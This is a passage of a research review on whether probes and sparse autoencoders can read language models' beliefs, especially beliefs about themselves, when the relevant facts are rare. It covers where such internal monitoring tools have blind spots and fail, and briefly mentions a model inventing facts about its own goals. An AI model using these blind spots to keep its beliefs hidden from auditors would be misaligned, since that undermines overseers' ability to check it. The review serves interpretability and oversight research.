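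In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and fewer than 20% of those they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps a model find an answer it has already stored. They acknowledge that the reason could instead be that a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts from which it could deduce the answer. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added about 20 points on unpopular facts and 11 on popular ones, which reduced the gap between them to 12.5 points.

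Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helped models answer simple questions they could almost never answer otherwise, but that invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely. Invented facts are a particular risk when a model reasons about its own goals or training, as Claude Opus 4's talk of paperclips suggests.

The way a model produces text may also hide rare facts. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out that common sampling settings discard unlikely tokens before the model picks one, and the right token for a rare fact is often among them. They also say that post-training can teach a model to give cautious or generic replies to obscure questions. Neither process removes the fact from the weights.

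### Answers that a model can rank but not produce

Calderon and colleagues inferred what models store from what they write, while Gekhman and colleagues, in *Inside-Out*, looked for stored facts in the activations. They pair correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and measure how well a model knows the fact, under a given scoring method, by the fraction $K$ of pairs in which that method scores the correct answer higher. External methods use only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output, while internal methods can also use its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average $K$ than every external one, by a statistically significant margin.

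Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", which is confusing because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. For Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion weights, the candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, making eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put only three pairs in the right order, with "BMW" far ahead of every other answer. The researchers also showed the model each answer, asked whether it was correct, and ranked the answers by the probability of the reply "True", which got five pairs right. A linear probe on the model's activations ranked all eight correctly.

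Across three models and four kinds of question, the probe's average $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external method. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. The probe ranked some correct answers first that the models never produced in 1,000 attempts. The models might still produce these answers with more attempts, since an answer with a one in 10,000 chance on each attempt would be missing from 1,000 attempts about nine times in ten. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among those the models did produce gave an accuracy of 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32% when the researchers added the correct answer wherever it was missing.

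Some knowledge that appears hidden inside a model can be largely recovered from its output scores, without a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" did nearly as well, at 0.89. The model favoured "yes" so strongly that variation in this difference never changed its answer. Correcting for this bias raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

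A uniform lean towards one reply cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. But Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own answers, ten simple features of the answer text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. A probe may therefore respond partly to what a correct answer tends to look like. Comparing answers to the same question, as *Inside-Out* does, reduces this problem but may not remove it. Calderon and colleagues add that a better prompt might elicit a fact that seems to be available only in the activations.

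*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) relates its results to the number of training documents, which *Inside-Out* does not. The researchers searched the public training text of OLMo 2, a family of open models, for entities that appear exactly once, and wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages that mention them. On these questions, a linear probe scored 84% while the models answered 54% correctly, and the gap was smaller in larger models. A probe's score and a model's accuracy measure different things, so the 30-point gap does not measure how much the models know but fail to express. The result still suggests that a single mention in training can leave information that a probe can detect.

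### Consequences for the premise about legibility

For frontier models, rarity seems to harm access to facts more than storage. A probe can't find a fact the model never stored, but it may still find one the model has stored and struggles to produce, because the observer supplies the complete statement. The model's activations only have to differ between the true statement about Paterson and a false one; the model doesn't have to produce "Love and Money" itself. This makes probing more like a multiple-choice question than an open one, so recall rates may overstate how much rarity reduces a fact's legibility.

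The size of the exaggeration is uncertain. The storage tests gave models a passage of about 100 words, whereas a truth probe usually reads one short sentence, which may not be enough for the model to recall a rare fact. Recall rates also do not show whether frequency affects the linear structure that probes depend on.

If the original context matters this much, some observers will be better able than others to read a model's beliefs about itself. A developer that trained a model on a document about the model's origin can put the opening of that document before the statement it wants to probe, but an outside auditor may not have the document. If the model learned a goal from rewards, there may be no such passage to use.

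### Facts that no reliable text states

Nearly all the studies of rare facts used facts that some reliable source states. Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia because developers are likely to favour it in training, and they warn that its facts are relatively prominent. Even the "rare" facts in their study come from an encyclopedia article. Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with no relevant documents. Pan and colleagues kept an answer only if authoritative sources, independent of the original web page, supported it. High storage rates for such facts do not show that a model would store a fact that no reliable source had stated.

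Facts about the model itself may be rare in its training data, since its developer may never publish which behaviors it rewarded in post-training. Some models even generate the wrong company name when asked who made them.

*LUMOS* compares facts in the training text with later events, which gives some idea of what happens when a model has no statement to learn from. In the largest OLMo 2 model, a linear probe scored 71% and 78% on two sets of facts from the training text, but only about 51% on two sets of events from after the model's release. Ye and colleagues had removed every recent question that any of their models could answer without options, which may account for part of the drop. When the prompt included five worked examples, the score on one of the recent sets rose to 70%.

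Pretraining text contains hardly any information about a model's own post-training, just as OLMo 2's pretraining text contains hardly any about later events.

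## Corpus counts and the internal structure of rare facts

A model can use its whole network to recall a fact, but a linear probe can use only a weighted sum of activations. A fact can therefore be easy for the model to recall but hard for a probe to read. To find out whether rarity makes facts harder to read, some researchers have counted how often facts or concepts appear in training text and then looked for them inside the model. They have used linear relational embeddings, which test whether one simple formula maps every subject of a relation to its object, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that nobody chose in advance.

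### One formula for a whole relation

Many facts connect a subject to an object through a relation, as "plays the instrument" connects Miles Davis to the trumpet. When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", its early layers collect information about Davis in the activation at the last token of his name. Later layers combine that activation with the rest of the prompt and compute a final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one linear formula could replace the complicated steps in the later layers:

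$$o \approx Ws + b.$$

Here $s$ is the subject's activation in a middle layer, $o$ is the final activation, $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a vector. If the same $W$ and $b$ work for every musician, the relation has a *linear relational embedding*, and an observer can infer a musician's instrument from the activation for the name.

Hernandez and colleagues calculated $W$ and $b$ from the model's own behaviour. Taking one musician, they measured how much each entry of $o$ changes in response to a tiny change in each entry of $s$. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian. They did this for eight musicians and averaged the results:

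$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right],$$

where $F$ is the model's own computation and $J_i$ is the Jacobian for musician $i$. If $s$ and $o$ were single numbers, this would mean drawing tangents to a curve at eight points and averaging their slopes and intercepts. A tangent is a good guide only near the point where it touches the curve, so the average can fit other musicians only if the curve is nearly straight. In practice the estimated slope was too shallow, and the researchers multiplied $W$ by a constant to correct it.

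They scored each formula in two ways. *Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the formula gives the same next token as the full model. *Causality* measures whether the formula can also control the model. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the researchers take the final activation $o'$ for a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and run the formula backwards to find the change in $s$ that should produce it:

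$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o).$$

The edit adds $\Delta s$, computed with an approximate inverse of $W$, to Davis's activation, and the rest of the model then runs as usual. Causality is the share of such edits that succeed.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and included only facts that the model recalled correctly. Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations but low for some others, such as the one between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J recalled those facts too, so it must have used some computation that the formula does not capture.

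### Co-occurrence counts and linear structure

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, investigated whether frequency explains which relations have this structure. They studied 25 factual relations from the same collection, with 10,488 different subjects and objects, in GPT-J and the one-billion-weight and seven-billion-weight versions of OLMo. OLMo's developers have published its training text in the order the model processed it, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Merullo and colleagues used eight checkpoints, ranging from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens into training. For each one, they counted how often each fact's subject and object had appeared together in a training sequence up to that point.

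A relation's average co-occurrence count correlated strongly with its causality score (0.82). The correlation was weaker for counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). The researchers relied on causality because faithfulness can be misleadingly high when a model gives the same answer to nearly everything, as early checkpoints often do.

Relations almost always had causality scores above 0.9 once their average count passed about 1,000 co-occurrences for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo model. These thresholds suggest that larger models need fewer examples, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish this. It made little difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. Very common relations already had the structure after 41 billion tokens, when the model was still weak overall.

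The relation between stars and their constellations may be an example of a rare fact that a model can recall but an observer cannot easily read. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average. With five worked examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo model named the right constellation 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%. Some star names contain the answer, which weakens this evidence. "Cnc" in "rho01 Cnc" is the standard abbreviation for the constellation Cancer, so the model may sometimes have decoded the name instead of recalling a fact.

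Gaps of this size were unusual. Only one other relation, between products and the companies that make them, had accuracy far above its causality score. Across all relations in the fully trained model, the two scores differed by 11 points on average. For foods and their countries of origin, causality was higher than accuracy at one point in training, at 65% compared with 42%. For most of these relations, linear structure and recall developed roughly together.

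The correlation does not show that frequency creates the structure, because common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as appearing in more varied contexts. Merullo and colleagues say that they cannot draw causal conclusions because that would require pretraining models again on altered text, which takes a lot of compute. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes an intervention that takes less. Researchers take the batch of pretraining text that comes just before a model learns a fact, replace the documents in which the fact's two terms appear together, and check whether the model still learns the fact. The replacement affects 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and the batch. The experiment measures recall, but researchers could measure causality scores after the same edits.

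### A rival explanation based on salience

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link with co-occurrence. They tested 28 relations in the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. Faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence counts and 0.57 with counts of the object alone. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Rohweder and colleagues used faithfulness instead of causality, correlated ranks instead of raw values, and counted whole documents instead of training sequences. Even so, the result makes it less likely that co-occurrence matters most.

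Rohweder and colleagues suggest that a relation has linear structure when its object is *salient*, that is, when the subject's name readily brings it up. To measure salience, they gave the model a neutral prompt, such as "Miles Davis is known for", and used Jacobians to estimate which words the activation for the name tended to produce. They then checked how high the model's answer for the relation ranked among those words. The measure uses no information about the relation, yet it correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. People are seldom known for who their father is, and faithfulness for that relation was 7%, compared with 88% for a country's capital, which is salient.

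If this explanation is right, a model's developer might be easy to read even when few passages name it, because the model's name is closely associated with the company. Details of the model's training would be much less salient. A name's other associations can also confuse the measure. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, it returned the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for work on whistleblowing. Claude is also a first name and Gemini is also a constellation, so those names could cause similar confusion.

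### Thresholds that hide a missing fact

The thresholds reported by Merullo and colleagues are averages over a relation, which makes them a poor guide to any single fact. Suppose a researcher tests the relation between AI models and their developers on ten pairs. Nine are older models, each of which appears with its developer in 5,000 training sequences. The tenth is the new model that the researcher is studying, and it never appears in its own pretraining text. The average count is

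$$\frac{9 \times 5{,}000 + 0}{10} = 4{,}500,$$

which is above the threshold for all three models in the study. If edits worked for the nine older models and failed for the new one, causality would be 90%. The researcher could easily conclude that the new model's belief about its developer is legible, although the pretraining text never gave it one.

The formula would still produce an answer for the new model. That answer might be correct, perhaps because the new model's name resembles those of older models from the same company. But it would be a guess based on the name, and the researcher could not tell this from the average score.

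Merullo and colleagues encountered the difference between relations and single facts when they tried to infer frequency from linear structure. They trained a statistical model to use scores such as faithfulness and causality to estimate how often a term appeared in pretraining text. Its estimates for objects were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but its estimates of co-occurrence counts were hardly better than always guessing the average. Individual errors could be large. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the statistical model estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry. An outside auditor could not rely on this method to find out how often a company's private training text named the company as a model's developer.

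A small test by Rohweder and colleagues compared single facts within a relation. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and whose capital OLMo 3 named correctly, so poor recall cannot explain differences in the results. The linear formula gave the right capital for seven of the nine countries in the original collection but only five of the 13 the researchers added, which are rarer in text. Its wrong answers included Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco. The argument from rarity predicts this pattern, but with so few countries, a gap this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

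### What linear structure changes in the model

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found that linear structure, which makes a fact easier for observers to read, also predicts what a model can learn next. They took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label ("crab" for Europe, "zebra" for Asia). They then trained the models on some of the labels without mentioning continents, for example that the emblem of Paris in an imaginary novel is a crab. A model that drew on its knowledge of continents could work out that the emblem of Munich should also be a crab.

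Across 70 relations, success on new places correlated strongly with how well a linear probe could read the original answers before this training, at between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of the 11 models. Recall was a weaker predictor, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74. When Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the size of the relation and how often its subjects appear in a large public corpus, the probe's correlations were still between 0.70 and 0.82. The models' mistakes were consistent with this. When a model gave Munich the wrong animal, the continent that animal stood for was more often among the probe's top answers than among the model's own.

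Mehri and Schütze call facts *inert* when a model can recall them but cannot build on them in a given task. A model's belief about itself could also be inert. For example, the model might correctly name its developer when asked, but fail to connect later training on that developer's policies with what it knew. If a probe could not read such a belief, the failure would reflect a real weakness in how the model had stored it. But subject frequency explained little of the difference between relations, so rarity may not be the main reason that facts become inert.

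### Dictionaries of features

Researchers can use a linear relational embedding to test only relations they have already thought of. Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction. They are based on the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and that it fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. Only a few concepts are relevant to any one token, so it should be possible to describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list, called a dictionary.

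To build the dictionary, researchers train a small separate network on a model's activations. For an activation $x$, the network computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for every feature $i$, which is zero for most of them. It then tries to rebuild the activation from the features' directions $d_i$ and a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

If each direction has length 1, training minimises

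$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, then test the interpretation by changing the feature's strength and observing the model's output.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the model's middle layer. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

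"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined which concepts had a feature of their own, testing 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones usually did not. The required frequency was similar in all four categories and fell as the dictionaries of features grew. About 12 million features in the largest dictionary were ever active, and a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it appeared slightly less than once in every 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion active features to have the same chance.

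This pattern is unsurprising given the training objective. A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training uses them where they reduce the average error most. A feature for a very rare concept hardly reduces that error.

A model can have a concept even when researchers find no feature for it. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The activations could still represent the other boroughs as combinations of other features. They point out, for example, that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

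### Poor representation and blind spots

When a tool fails to find a rare fact, the model may represent the fact poorly, or the tool may be unable to detect it. The Sonnet study cannot separate these explanations for rare concepts in general, because the dictionaries were trained on text very similar to Sonnet's pretraining text, so a concept that was rare in one was usually rare in the other. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether a concept's frequency in the dictionaries' training text or in Sonnet's mattered.

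Researchers can look for a dictionary's blind spots by improving the dictionary without changing the model. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a general-purpose dictionary for the small model Gemma 2B. They used a short sample of physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens of related text on the web, and continued training the dictionary on that text. It then had features for many more rare physics terms than a dictionary trained further on general web text. The model was the same in both cases, so the general dictionary had missed information that was in the model's activations.

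They also tried changing the training objective. In place of the average error over $N$ passages, they used

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{tL_j}\right),$$

where $L_j$ is the error on passage $j$. For large values of $t$, the passages with the worst errors dominate the total, so a dictionary can no longer do well by ignoring unusual ones. This helped the dictionary to cover rare concepts, at some cost to how precisely its features could control them.

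*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different cause of blind spots. Ordinary training adjusts a feature's direction mainly when the feature is active, so a feature active on one token in 10,000 gets about a hundredth of the corrections of one active on one token in 100. Vafaii and colleagues rescale the adjustments to compensate, and they prove that rare and common features are then learned at the same rate once their directions are close to correct. On artificial data, where the researchers knew all the true features, their method detected rare ones with few misses or false alarms. On activations from Gemma 2, it matched existing dictionaries at detecting labelled concepts after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for those dictionaries. The concepts were not specifically rare, so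 the best evidence on rarity still comes from the artificial data.

Better tools can show that a fact was legible all along, but if they still can't read it, that does not prove that the model represents it poorly, since an even better tool might succeed. To test for poor representation, researchers would have to vary how often the model's own training text states the fact while keeping the tool the same.

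Linear relational embeddings can also score well for the wrong reasons, because an answer usually counts as correct if its first token is right. For 54 of the 91 people whose university Rohweder and colleagues asked about, the model's first token was "University". Two relations, about the years of presidents' births and elections, at first had perfect faithfulness because both the model and the embedding produced a space before the number. After the researchers corrected this, the scores fell to 74% and 79%. A similar error could make a belief about an AI model's origin seem legible if every possible answer began with the same word.

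### A concept of itself that the dictionary never saw

Templeton and colleagues also looked at which features became active when people asked Sonnet about itself. They used questions such as "What is it like to be you?" and "How do you feel?", and ignored features that were just as active for a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, robots, being trapped, service work, and AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Another responded to people who say they are fine without meaning it.

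These features represent concepts and do not reveal what Sonnet believed about itself. Templeton and colleagues note that a model might use a feature for dangerous AI while explaining that the model itself is harmless. One feature seemed to have a more direct role in how Sonnet represented itself. It responded to dialogue and assistants in ordinary text and was active in a wide range of conversations with Sonnet. When the researchers set this feature to a strongly negative value, Sonnet answered "Who are you?" by saying it was a person.

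The text used to train the dictionaries contained no conversations in the format that Sonnet uses with its users. Sonnet's concept of itself may have been active in every reply it gave, but the dictionaries could not learn a feature for it from those replies. They could represent the concept only with features learned from other text, such as stories about robots and ghosts.

The results therefore have two possible explanations. Sonnet's representation of itself may be built from familiar ideas about AI, which would fit Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant. Or post-training may have produced a more specific concept, which the dictionaries split into the nearest features they had. Some of that concept could also be in the part of the activations that the dictionaries did not reconstruct, which was up to 35% of the variance.

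Gaps in the dictionaries' coverage are a plausible explanation for at least part of their results. Post-training strongly favors representing the Assistant well, but the link between frequency and features suggests that a concept missing from a dictionary's training text will probably not get its own feature, however well the model represents it.

Researchers could test this by continuing to train a dictionary on a mixture of ordinary text and conversations with the model, much as Muhamed and colleagues did with physics. A blind spot would be the better explanation if a new feature appeared that responded to the model's own replies on many topics, stayed inactive for fictional assistants, and changed the model's descriptions of itself when researchers altered the feature's strength. The mixture needs ordinary text because the reconstruction includes a constant vector $b$. If every training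 passage were a conversation with the model, training could store an always-active concept of the Assistant in $b$, where it would not count as an active feature, and no separate feature would appear.

Even a clear feature for the Assistant would not make particular facts about it legible. The model could represent the speaker of its replies well and still not reliably link that speaker to the company that trained it. Co-occurrence counts are a poor way to look for such a link because they are based on the model's name, and the model usually calls itself "I" in its replies. A researcher could instead count the post-training examples in which the Assistant truthfully states a fact about itself, and fit a linear formula to the activation at "I" or "you". That would require access to the post-training data, which developers of commercial models seldom publish.

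## Tests of truth probes on unfamiliar statements

Researchers usually train truth probes on sentences about subjects such as cities, and statements about a model's own training are quite different from these. A statement can be unfamiliar in its wording, such as a sentence about Paris garbled by typos, or in its content, such as an ordinary sentence about a city that no training text mentions.

### The hope of a single truth direction

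In 2023, Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction that worked across subjects and sentence forms. They used only simple statements that their models very likely understood, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false). Probes trained on sentences about cities and their negations were 96% accurate on negated statements about Spanish–English translations in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and 99% accurate in the 70-billion-weight version. Garg later gave the same task to a classifier that used only the statements' wording, and it scored 50%.

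The probes were not simply detecting likely text either. After "The city of Paris is not in", the larger model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the sentence false. Across the negated translations, the truth of a sentence correlated at −0.89 with the probability this model assigned to it, so a probe for likely text would have got most of them wrong.

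Probes did less well in other tests. Those trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" were right about only 7% of sentences of the form "x is smaller than y" in the smaller model, so their readings were almost exactly reversed. In the larger model, they were right about 55%.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried to fix the probes that had failed on negated sentences. These small neural networks were only 37–41% accurate on negated scientific facts. Adding the original, un-negated facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to just 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not in other sentences.

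### How training could produce a truth direction

Burns had argued that registering whether earlier statements are true helps a model predict later ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give a similar explanation, based on the tendency of true statements to appear near each other, as false ones also do. In a corpus of annotated news articles, 2.1% of the event mentions with a definite label were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false mentions were distributed at random.

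Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy world on this idea. Every training example names a subject and an attribute, then a second subject and its attribute, for instance France's capital and Paris, followed by Churchill's nationality and British. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that can tell from the first pair whether the example is truthful can predict the last attribute better. If the number of possible attributes is very large, the average saving in prediction error is

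$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho),$$

which reaches its maximum of one bit when half the examples are truthful.

Small models trained on such examples first memorised the correct attributes and only later developed a truth direction. They seem to compute it by comparing the stated attribute with their own prediction. When a model reaches "Paris", for example, it already has a prediction for France's capital, and its activation depends on whether the two match.

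In this toy world, a statement counts as true if it pairs a subject with the attribute that usually follows it in the training text. If large models work the same way, a truth direction would score a common falsehood about who developed a model as true. If the text never linked the model to any developer, there would be no stored prediction to compare with the statement.

### Familiar facts in unfamiliar wording

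A probe can fail on a new kind of sentence even when the model represents the truth of such sentences well, if it does so along a direction the probe did not learn. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, accounted for this by training new probes on altered sentences and testing them on other sentences with the same alteration. A new probe should succeed if only the direction has changed. If it also does badly, the activations distinguish true from false less clearly, at least in the layers the researchers examined.

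Probes that Haller and colleagues trained on negated sentences did as well as probes trained on the originals. The failure with negation that Levinstein and Herrmann had found was therefore probably a fault in their probes rather than in the models' representation of negated facts.

Haller and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models with one billion to 70 billion weights. They used four collections of statements, one of simple true–false sentences and three of multiple-choice questions with one possible answer attached. They altered the statements by adding up to five typos each, inserting stray punctuation, or machine-translating them into French or Spanish. They also rearranged sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). This was the only rewording in the usual sense, because it is hard to generate unusual paraphrases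 automatically and be sure that they keep their meaning.

To put all these changes on one scale, the researchers measured how unfamiliar each altered collection was by its average perplexity. For a statement of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token gets a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Perplexity is only a stand-in for how well the training text covers a statement, so Haller and colleagues checked it by counting how often each six-token sequence in the statements occurred in OLMo's training text. Across 12 versions of the true–false collection, average perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with the logarithm of the average count, and the main result held when they used counts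 instead of perplexity.

In Llama 3.1 8B, three methods of classifying statements as true or false all scored an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original true–false sentences. Two were activation probes, one linear and one a small neural network. The third, called P(True), asks the model whether a statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two answers. All three did worse as perplexity rose, with fitted slopes of −0.43 and −0.46 for the activation probes and −0.64 for P(True).

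These slopes are best used as a rough ranking. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but some are steeper than −1, the limit for a fully standardised slope with a single predictor. A slope near zero can also be misleading. The smallest Llama model began at an AUROC of only 0.59, which had little room to fall, so the researchers left it out when comparing models of different sizes.

Comparing the probes with P(True) helps show whether the alterations made beliefs harder to read or harder for the model to form. The eight-billion-parameter model's own answers deteriorated faster than the probes of its activations did, so typos and odd punctuation seem to have made the statements harder for the model to judge.

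The 70-billion-weight model looks more like a case of lost legibility. The slope was only −0.37 for its own answers, but −0.98 for the linear probe and −1.53 for the neural network. However, the researchers tried only six of the model's 80 layers, and none between the 28th and the last eight. This is a serious gap because Poulis and colleagues had earlier found that truth directions change a good deal from layer to layer, so a readable direction could lie in the layers that nobody checked.

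Haller and colleagues also separately analyzed the questions that the eight-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. Probe scores started higher on these but fell at about the same rate as on the full set. A correct answer to the original question therefore did not indicate that the probe could still read the belief when the wording changed. The researchers did not check whether the model could still answer the altered questions, so some of the decline may again be due to a loss of understanding.

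### Topics that the training text covers well

Haller and colleagues compared the 57 topics of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and found that the probe's score withstood these alterations no better on topics common in pretraining text than on obscure ones. If familiarity made truth easier to read, the score should have held up better on the common topics. It dropped steeply on American history questions, which had low perplexity, and hardly dropped on electrical engineering questions, which had high perplexity.

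History and electrical engineering are a poor match because the history questions are more than ten times as long and the probe started at only 0.64 on electrical engineering. Nutrition and philosophy are a fairer comparison, with questions of similar length and starting scores of 0.80 and 0.79. The wording of the nutrition questions is much more common than that of the philosophy questions, by both perplexity and sequence counts. Yet the probe's score declined more steeply on nutrition, with a slope of −0.92 against −0.49 for philosophy.

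Part of this reversal could come from measuring the slope as the loss in AUROC per unit of added perplexity. If typos add less perplexity to text that was already easy to predict, that text will have a steeper slope for the same loss in AUROC. So there is little reason to think that good coverage does harm, but the results also don't support the idea that it is protective.

The finding counts against a simple version of the argument from rarity, which holds that more text about a subject makes beliefs about it easier to read. It leaves open whether the number of times that text states a particular fact matters. Merullo and colleagues measured something closer to this when they found frequency thresholds for linear structure. Perplexity and sequence counts both concern phrasing, and a textbook could repeat the standard phrases of nutrition thousands of times but mention a particular fact about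 selenium once.

The probes scored much lower on the French and Spanish translations than on the English sentences, even though the model's perplexity was no higher on the translations. This is another limit of perplexity as a measure, because a probe may fail to read a belief even when the wording is ordinary.

### Invented cities and fictional ones

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) kept the wording plain and varied the content. Their method, P-StaT, uses statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some are about fiction that a model has probably encountered in training, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" (from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*). Others are about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They matched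 the letter-pair frequencies of the invented names to those of real or fictional names, so that odd spelling alone would not explain a difference in results.

The beliefs under test are ordinary truths, such as that Surat is in India. The unfamiliar statements serve to disturb them. A *retraction* occurs when a model, or a probe, accepts a true statement at first but no longer accepts it after the disturbance. If $B_0$ is the set of true statements accepted at first and $B$ the set accepted afterwards, the retraction rate is

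$$\frac{|B_0 \setminus B|}{|B_0|},$$

the share of the original beliefs that disappear. If a model accepts 80 true statements at first and 40 of those 80 afterwards, the rate is 0.5, even if it has meanwhile accepted some that it first rejected.

In the prompted tests, Dies and colleagues gave 21 open models prompts that began with 100 fictional or invented statements and then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. For city locations, the median retraction rates were 0.51 and 0.53 after two sets of invented statements, 0.27 after fictional statements in general, and 0.17 after statements that are true within their own fiction. For word definitions, the rates were 0.49 and 0.67 after invented statements and 0.34 and 0.29 after fictional ones. An answer of "neither" counts as a retraction, so a hundred meaningless sentences may simply have led some models to treat "neither"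 as the expected reply.

In the probe tests, the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed which statements were labelled true. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then relabelled the invented statements as true, retrained it, and checked which of the originally true statements it no longer classified as true. Retraction rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medical treatments and 0.08 for definitions. Invented statements often disturbed the probe at least as much as fictional ones, but the effects were small and the order was not consistent.

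The probes read activations for each statement on its own, without the hundred sentences in the prompt that had changed the models' answers, so this contrast can't show that the models' inner beliefs held firm while their answers wavered. The low rates show that a probe can classify invented statements as true and still identify real truths, but they are much weaker evidence of how stable the models' beliefs are.

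One exploratory result does concern the familiarity of the belief itself. Dies and colleagues grouped the retracted statements by their activations and used another language model to suggest what each group had in common. In 15 of the 21 models, one theme was rare or obscure concepts, such as ptomaine, an old term for a product of decay. Another theme was ambiguous names, such as Lima for the city in Ohio. The researchers suppose the obscure concepts are rare in pretraining text, but they had no counts to confirm this.

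### Truth directions that differ between tasks

Reading beliefs in a new area also requires knowing whether the old direction applies there. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used seven sets of questions to train probes to judge whether a model's own answers were correct. Probes transferred between three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between general knowledge, biology and mathematics. For most pairs of tasks, the two probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so they were more than 60 degrees apart.

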